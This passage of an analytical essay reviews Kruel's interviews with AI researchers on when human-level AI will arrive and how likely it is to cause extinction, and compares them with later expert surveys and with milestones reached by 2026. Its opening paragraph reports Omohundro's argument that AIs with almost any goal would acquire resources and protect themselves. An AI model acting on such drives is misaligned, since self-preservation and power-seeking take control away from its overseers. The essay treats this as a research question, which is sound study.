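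Kruel was closer to Hayes on this. Some readers complained that most of the experts did not know the AI researcher Steve Omohundro's paper *The Basic AI Drives*, which argues that AIs with almost any goal will tend to acquire resources and protect themselves. Kruel found the paper unconvincing because it assumed an AI that takes every goal to its logical extreme, and such an AI would behave this way. He believed that most researchers wanted tools without lasting goals. A reader answered that a company would build an AI to maximise its profits if it could. Demski also thought that some of the danger would come from industrial systems that began as tools and were later given general planning abilities to increase things like cash flow or ad clicks.

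Hayes gave a good reason to think that a safe question-answering machine is possible. To justify his estimate of zero, he would also have to show that nobody will ever build an unsafe one. His only support for this was that, as far as he knew, nobody was trying to give machines ambitions.

### Nilsson's two numbers

Readers of the second group post were puzzled that Nilsson gave a 90% chance of massively superhuman intelligence within five years of human-level AI but only a 0.01% chance of extinction this century. The two estimates are consistent, but holding both requires great confidence that superhuman AI would not kill everyone. He gave even odds of AI that could do 80% of human jobs by 2050. If his 90% estimate applies to such AI, the chance of superhuman AI by 2055 is at least 45%. For extinction to stay at 0.01%, the chance that superhuman AI kills everyone before 2100 can be no more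 than about 1 in 4,500. If his 0.01% was already conditional on badly done AI, the limit is about 1 in 9,000.

The best way to reconcile Nilsson's answers is to look at what he meant by "superhuman". He said he was measuring by his employment test, so his superhuman machine might be one that does human jobs extremely well. One reader thought that people automating production would get machines whose goal was to fill orders for paperclips, rather than to make as many as possible. Another suggested that Nilsson might not expect superior intelligence to give a machine much power. Nilsson may also have expected researchers to make AI safe in practice even if they couldn't prove it was safe, especially as he wanted spending on safety to grow.

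The numbers are much harder to defend if "superhuman" means far better than people at everything, including strategy and persuasion. Anyone who sees even a 1% chance that such a machine would cause extinction this century should put the overall risk at 0.45% or more, which is at least 45 times Nilsson's figure. Haste may explain the gap, since Nilsson described his own answers as "maybe hasty". He did know the argument, because he sent Kruel an essay by Omohundro on the morality of robots.

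### Whether to work on safety now

Legg called the question of whether safety should come first a chicken-and-egg problem. Researchers did not agree on what intelligence was or how a human-level AI would work, so they could hardly make one safe. He thought some theoretical questions were worth studying, but expected abstract analysis to be very shaky without a concrete understanding of AGI. A reader disagreed, proposing that researchers first describe a range of possible designs, verify that all were safe, and then explore within that range. That would work only if they could describe the right range before they had a working example.

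Legg wanted "much more" money for reducing the risk, but he thought the main obstacle was cultural. He thought serious study of AGI risks would stay on the fringe until people expected to see AGI in their lifetimes. Nilsson wanted a little more money immediately and much more as AGI came closer. Demski wanted moderately more, since almost nobody was working on safety, but opposed stopping progress in the meantime. Uther thought a small number of researchers was enough. Rohrer wanted no extra money, and Finin answered "No" when asked whether safety should come first.

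Many of the objections were to the word "provably". Wang asked what would have happened if the Wright brothers had needed a proof of safety before building an aeroplane. He expected an AI's behaviour to depend heavily on its experience, so people would have to educate it to be friendly. Hall compared the demand to requiring proof from a baby's DNA that the baby would never sin, and preferred ordinary testing and quality assurance. Littman said that "humans aren't even provably friendly to us". These objections count against demanding a mathematical proof, but much less against trying to reduce the risk. Demski thought Kruel should have framed the question in terms of reducing risk.

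According to *Conversation with Michael Littman* (2017), Littman also saw no value in work on long-term AI risk, because he thought machines as smart as humans would come, but only in the distant future. In *Why AI isn’t as scary as you think with Michael Littman* (2025), a podcast from the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute (Amii), he was still reassuring, saying that people, not programs, are in charge.

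Schmidhuber thought that attempts to make all AIs provably friendly "seem doomed". He expected that once someone published a practical recipe for self-improving AI, many users would give their AIs many different goals, some of which would conflict with human ones. The AIs whose goals best helped them multiply would win, and the survivors would decide afterwards which values had been good. One reader was shocked that he did not conclude that the recipe should not be published.

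A few years earlier, Demski had offered to work on the logic of reasoning with Eliezer Yudkowsky, SIAI's best-known researcher. Yudkowsky asked him by phone whether he would publish the correct logic if he found it. Demski said yes, and Yudkowsky decided that working with him was too risky.

Legg thought awareness of the risks was too low, but he called it a double-edged sword because by the time mainstream researchers began to worry, large companies or governments might "secretly panic" and start an arms race. Hall could imagine extinction only if a military built a doomsday machine and a rival called its bluff. His defence was for the rest of the world to become "as smart as possible as fast as possible". If everyone followed that advice, the result might resemble the race Legg feared.

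### AI among other dangers

Legg ranked AI as the top risk for the century, with an engineered pathogen a close second. Few others agreed. Nilsson was more concerned about nuclear terrorism and environmental damage, Demski about a world war and global warming, and Rohrer about new variants of existing viruses and bacteria. Uther also thought global warming was far more important than AI. Schmidhuber said only that the risks from AI were less predictable.

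Readers complained that the experts were confusing terrible events with extinction, since neither global warming nor a nuclear war was likely to kill everyone. Hayes, however, worried most about warming because it might end the present civilisation, and said he did not expect it to end the species. Kruel had encouraged such answers by asking which risk would do most harm to the respondent's "personal long-term goals", and a disaster that killed half of humanity would ruin most people's goals. One commenter was about 20 times as concerned about a risk that might kill everyone as about one that might kill a tenth of humanity, although the first would kill only ten times as many people.

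### Legg's answer in the press

People who publicised the interviews highlighted very different parts of them. IIIM, an Icelandic institute for AI research, published a notice titled *Experts’ Answers to Kruel’s Questions on the Risks of AI*, which presented the replies of Kristinn Thórisson and John Laird as helping to "dispel some concerns and misconceptions".

After Google bought DeepMind in 2014, a news article about Google's internal committee on AI said Legg thought "the team's advances" could cause human extinction. It quoted his remarks from the interview that human extinction would probably occur eventually, that technology would probably play a part, and that AI was his number one risk for the century.

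Legg did say these things, but he had not mentioned DeepMind's work in the interview. The article cut the quotation off just before he distinguished extinction within a year of human-level AI from extinction within a million years. Without that distinction, his remark about humanity's eventual fate reads like a forecast about his own company. The article also omitted his most frightening remark, "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%", along with his statement that nobody had a good estimate and his mention of an engineered pathogen, which he ranked a close second.

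## How the interviews compare with formal surveys and with events

A formal survey starts with a list of people to ask, which Kruel did not have. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) wrote to 549 people in four groups of researchers and received 170 answers. The list let them report response rates, such as 65% for people at an AGI conference and 10% for a Greek AI association. Everyone answered the same questions, whereas Kruel changed his wording as he went. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) left the subject of their survey out of the invitation so that strong opinions about it would not decide who took part. They then compared the people who answered with a sample of those who did not, and found little difference in seniority, citations or country. They also combined all the answers by one method,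 while Kruel left others to combine his.

Kruel's interviews include names, explanations and objections that most surveys leave out. Littman's date of 2050 would look as solid as any other in a spreadsheet, but because his name was on it, a reader could ask him about it and learn that he was mostly joking. Journalists could ask Legg about his forecast twelve years later. Hayes could reject the question and explain why, whereas an expert in Müller and Bostrom's survey who objected that nobody could say what a "typical human" is was persuaded by them to answer anyway, and the published dates don't show the objection.

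Some newer surveys do collect reasons. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), a report by the Forecasting Research Institute, experts wrote more than 460,000 words of explanation in the panel's first three rounds.

### The surveys side by side

The surveys closest in time to Kruel's interviews were small. For *How long until human-level AI?* (2011), Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel questioned people at a 2009 conference on AGI. For *Machine Intelligence Survey* (2011), Sandberg and Bostrom took an informal poll at a conference of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, five months before Kruel's first email.

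The later surveys went to researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences. Grace and her colleagues ran their survey in 2016 and repeated it in 2022 (AI Impacts, *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2022) and 2023 (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). Between the first two, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues ran a similar survey with a reworded definition (*Forecasting AI Progress*, 2022). The most recent forecasts are in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), where superforecasters are people with a record of unusually accurate predictions.

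| Survey | Who answered | Event | 10% / 50% / 90% dates | Extinction or similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baum and colleagues, 2009 | 21 people at an AGI conference; response rate unknown | AI passes a Turing test | 2020 / 2040 / 2075 | – |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011 | 35 people at a conference (41%) | "Human-level machine intelligence" | 2028 / 2050 / 2150 | – |
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170 of 549 (31%) | AI can do most human professions at least as well as a typical human | 2022 / 2040 / 2075 | Mean 18%, "existential catastrophe" |
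| Grace and colleagues, 2016 | 352 of 1,634 authors (21%) | Unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2025 / 2061 / – | Median 5%, "extremely bad" |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | 296 researchers | Reworded version of the 2016 event | – / 2060 / – | Median 2%, "extremely bad" |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | 738 of about 4,271 authors (17%) | As in 2016 | 2029 / 2060 / – | Median 5%, "extremely bad" |
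| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | 2,778 authors (15%) | As in 2016 | 2027 / 2047 / – | Median 5%, "extremely bad" |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | Panel of experts; total not given | AI beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | – / 2050 / –, assuming it comes before 2100 | – |

For the surveys of 2016, 2022 and 2023, the researchers fitted a curve to each person's three answers, averaged the curves, and found when the average reached 50%. They reported that date instead of the median answer.

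Sandberg and Bostrom's poll most closely matches Kruel's early interviews. His first question about dates repeated theirs word for word, except that AI Impacts' *FHI Winter Intelligence Survey* records an extra sentence in the poll's version inviting people to answer "never". Of the thirteen full answers listed earlier, five were to Kruel's "human-level" wording, and their median date is 2052, close to the poll's 2050. The seven people who answered his revised wording have a median of 2030. The groups are tiny, but the difference suggests that the AGI specialists who answered in the later rounds strongly influenced Kruel's overall median of 2035.

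### Why the medians can't be ranked

The change in the 50% column between 2013 and 2016 may reflect a difference in the questions rather than growing pessimism among experts. A machine that can do most professions may still be unable to do some tasks, so the event in the 2016 survey should come later. Grace and her colleagues said that their definition was more demanding. Kruel's revised question is different again, since it leaves out most manual work.

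Even within one survey, the answer depends heavily on how researchers ask. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked some people when machines would do every task better and more cheaply, and others when machines could do every occupation. Respondents gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations, although an occupation is more or less a set of tasks. They also asked half the respondents for the year by which an event would reach a given probability, and the other half for its probability by a given year. For the same event, the 50% date was 17 years away in the first group and 34 years away in the second.

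Kruel always gave a probability and asked for a year, which draws earlier dates than giving a year and asking for a probability. The fairest comparison with his figure of 2035 is therefore the 17-year wait, which gives 2040, though for a much harder event.

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2050 needs a different adjustment. It is the date with a 50% chance if most of the panel agrees before 2100 that AGI exists. The median expert gave that condition an 80% chance, so the overall chance by 2050 is roughly 40%. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, which falls between 2050 and the experts' 75% date of 2065. The question is also about what panelists will say, which is not quite the same as what will be true. The institute revised its report after readers found an error in how it had reported an earlier question of this type, according to comments on the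 institute's *Introducing LEAP*.

In Müller and Bostrom's survey, 28 people answered "never" for the 90% date, and the published averages exclude them. Counting them as the latest answers would push the 90% median beyond 2075. The medians for Kruel's interviews also leave out some respondents, since they cover only full quantitative answers.

### A fiftyfold gap on extinction

Hayes, Nilsson, Finin, Demski, Rohrer, Gács and Legg gave Kruel numerical estimates of the risk of human extinction, with a median of 0.1%. The usual median in the later surveys is 5%, for an "extremely bad" outcome. That category covers more than extinction, which explains some of the difference. But Kruel asked about an AI without a proof of safety, which should have raised the estimates he received.

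I̶t is tempting to say that researchers became more worried after 2011.

 That can't be the whole story, because the most-cited researchers in Müller and Bostrom's survey gave existential catastrophe a mean of 8% in 2013.

The form of the question probably matters more. Müller and Bostrom's survey offered answers in steps of 1%, so nobody could choose Finin's 0.1% or Nilsson's 0.01%. The later surveys asked people to divide 100% among five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad, and a cautious person may well assign a few percent to each. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude between two ways of asking. The estimates were much lower when people first saw the odds of some rare events. With effects that large, neither 0.1% nor 5% is a precise measurement of what researchers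 believed.

Responses also varied widely around the medians. In 2022, a quarter of respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at zero, while 48% put it at 10% or more. In the Forecasting Research Institute's next survey, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 2% chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 if AI progress is slow, and a 10% chance if it is rapid.

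### Do AGI specialists answer too early?

Kruel's interviews drew heavily on AGI researchers, a possible source of bias, but Müller and Bostrom's formal survey was no better balanced in this respect. By AI Impacts' count, AGI researchers made up 37% of the Kruel respondents in MIRI's dataset. People from AGI conferences gave 42% of the answers in Müller and Bostrom's survey.

In *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, Walsh (2017) suspected that these specialists were predisposed to predict early dates, so he surveyed a broader group. The median dates for a 50% chance were 2061 among AI experts and 2065 among roboticists. By contrast, AI Impacts' *AGI-11 survey* found that nearly half of 60 people from a 2011 AGI conference expected AGI before 2030.

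In the comments on *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*, Carl Shulman, who wrote about AI risk, recalled a survey at an AGI conference in which the forecasts peaked within the next few decades, about the length of the respondents' careers, and then fell rapidly. From talking to such people, he thought some of them reasoned that their own approach had a good chance and that if they couldn't do it, nobody could. He also gave a less vain explanation, that researchers may assume only the techniques known today will ever exist. Because a technique takes decades to develop, they would expect today's techniques to have succeeded or failed in a few decades, and AI to either arrive by then or take a very long time.

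A reader replied that people who study the AGI literature more closely tend to expect AGI sooner, even when they hope it is far off. The reader doubted that the bias had much effect on Legg or Schmidhuber, and asked whether Shulman's outside view was better than their inside knowledge. This correlation doesn't show which is better, because people who already expect AGI soon have more reason to read about it.

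The gap between each person's 50% and 90% dates is better evidence. Someone who thinks AGI will come soon only if their own group builds it should give an early 50% date and a much later 90% date. Orseau's dates (2032 and 2100) fit that pattern, and Demski's (2027 and 2062) fit it less clearly. But Loosemore, Anderson, Hall and Ozkural all put their 90% date within 15 years of their 50% date. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, the AGI group's median 90% date was 2065, the earliest of the four groups. Most of these specialists apparently thought that AGI was coming soon whoever built it. They may have been overconfident, but not for the reason Shulman gave.

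### The milestones

Kruel asked some respondents what milestone would make them expect human-level AI within five years. Three answers are specific enough to check.

Levesque's milestone was the reading comprehension of a 10-year-old. AI had clearly reached this by March 2023, when OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 710 out of 800 on the reading and writing section of the SAT, an American university entrance test. The five years he gave therefore end in 2028.

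Finin chose a "well constructed, open ended" Turing test. In a 2025 experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, judges talked for five minutes with a person and a program, and took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. The test was open-ended because the judges could ask anything. It is debatable whether it was well constructed, since an expert with two hours would be harder to fool than an ordinary judge with five minutes. If the experiment counts as the test Finin chose, his period ends in 2030.

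Legg's milestone was a machine that learns a very wide range of games from what it perceives and transfers its understanding between them. DeepMind's early Atari programs learned from the screen but had to learn each game from scratch. Its SIMA agent, announced in 2024, came closer. It played several video games from the screen image, and training on some helped it play others it had not seen. But it mostly carried out short instructions, so I would count the milestone as partly met.

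 Legg himself promised only that "we'll be getting close".

The five-year periods have not ended, so none of these respondents has yet been proved wrong about what would follow. Legg's separate forecast of a "proto-AGI" by the end of 2019 was a little early. Machine-learning systems for vision, sound, movement and language existed by then, but DeepMind did not release Gato, which combined several such abilities in one network, until 2022.

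The commenter whom Kruel questioned under the Schmidhuber interview described another test, a program that turns random bits into pictures of Manhattan realistic enough to fool people. The commenter called this "impossibly distant" and gave human-level AI a 50% chance by 2150. Image generators that start from random noise could produce convincing street scenes by about 2022. The commenter made the 2150 forecast by counting "fundamental innovations", which they expected about once every 25 years. Another reader objected at the time that research output was growing exponentially, so there was no reason to expect innovations at a constant pace.

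Nilsson named no milestone, but he thought Geoffrey Hinton, Andrew Ng and others who modelled learning in the brain's cortex were "on the right track". A year later, a deep neural network by Hinton and two students won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and most of the later progress came from such networks. The anonymous expert who told Kruel that AI was at an impasse said so shortly before this progress.

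### Is the revised definition satisfied?

Kruel's revised question asked about AI "roughly as good as humans" at programming, engineering, mathematics and science, or "better, perhaps unevenly". Since "unevenly" qualifies "better", an AI could be far better than humans at one subject and only roughly as good at another, but it had to be at least roughly as good at all four.

AI has passed the mark in mathematics, because it has been used to solve major problems of a kind that few mathematicians ever solve. An AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the Millennium Prize problems, appeared in November 2026. That month, OpenAI also released an AI-generated proof of exactly how the number of arithmetic operations needed to multiply very large matrices grows with their size. Andreas Maier (November 2026) described this result in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI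 Claims, and Not 2*.

The evidence from everyday research is much weaker. Epoch AI (November 2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six recent models tasks from its own work, and none met its standard for employees on any task. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on first attempts and struggled to identify the key findings. OpenAI (November 2026), in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, estimated that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The rate ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code that serves models.

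These findings are compatible because they measure different things. A famous proof shows the best that AI can do on a precisely stated problem whose answer others can check, and failed attempts seldom make news. Epoch AI and OpenAI also counted failures, on work where part of the difficulty is deciding what matters. "Roughly as good as humans" sounds more like a claim about usual performance than about the best result.

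Whether current AI meets the definition depends largely on which humans Kruel meant. It easily does if the standard is an average adult. If the standard is a competent professional, it passes in mathematics but not reliably in science or programming, and there is little evidence on engineering. The professional standard fits a question about human-level AI better, so the better answer for December 2026 is "not yet". That may change soon, since OpenAI's success rate doubled in seven months.

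### What one outcome can settle

Seven of the thirteen respondents listed earlier gave a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2020 or sooner. It did not arrive by then, but an event with a 10% chance should fail to happen nine times out of ten. All seven were forecasting nearly the same event and would have succeeded or failed together, so their forecasts do not count as seven separate failures.

A 50% forecast is even harder to fault, because it gives both outcomes the same chance. Before the computer Watson played the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, the people in Sandberg and Bostrom's poll gave the machine a median 64.5% chance of winning, according to Anders Sandberg (2011). Watson's win fits a 64.5% forecast, but it fits a 90% forecast better, and it would not have been very surprising under a 40% forecast. Only a long run of forecasts can show whether things a person calls 50% likely happen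 about half the time.

A single outcome can still favour one forecaster over another. Hall's dates imply roughly a one-in-three chance that AI would meet the revised definition by the end of 2026. Korb gave only 10% by 2050, so if we assume he would have given 2% for 2026, Hall's probability was about 17 times Korb's. Hall's forecast does better by that factor if AI has met the definition. If it hasn't, Korb's does better, but only by a factor of about 1.5. Loosemore made the riskiest forecast, 90% by 2025. On the professional reading he has already missed, which is evidence that he was overconfident, though even well-calibrated 90% forecasts miss one time in ten.

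Formal surveys have an advantage here because they can cover many smaller events. In 2023, Grace and colleagues' respondents gave AI an even chance of being able to solve a problem like those on the Millennium Prize list within 27 years, but it took about three. In 2025, the median expert on the *Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* gave a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to, by 2040.

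However, success on short-range questions may be weak evidence of accuracy on long-range ones. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that people who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 predicted the AI progress of 2025 about as well as people who expected it later.
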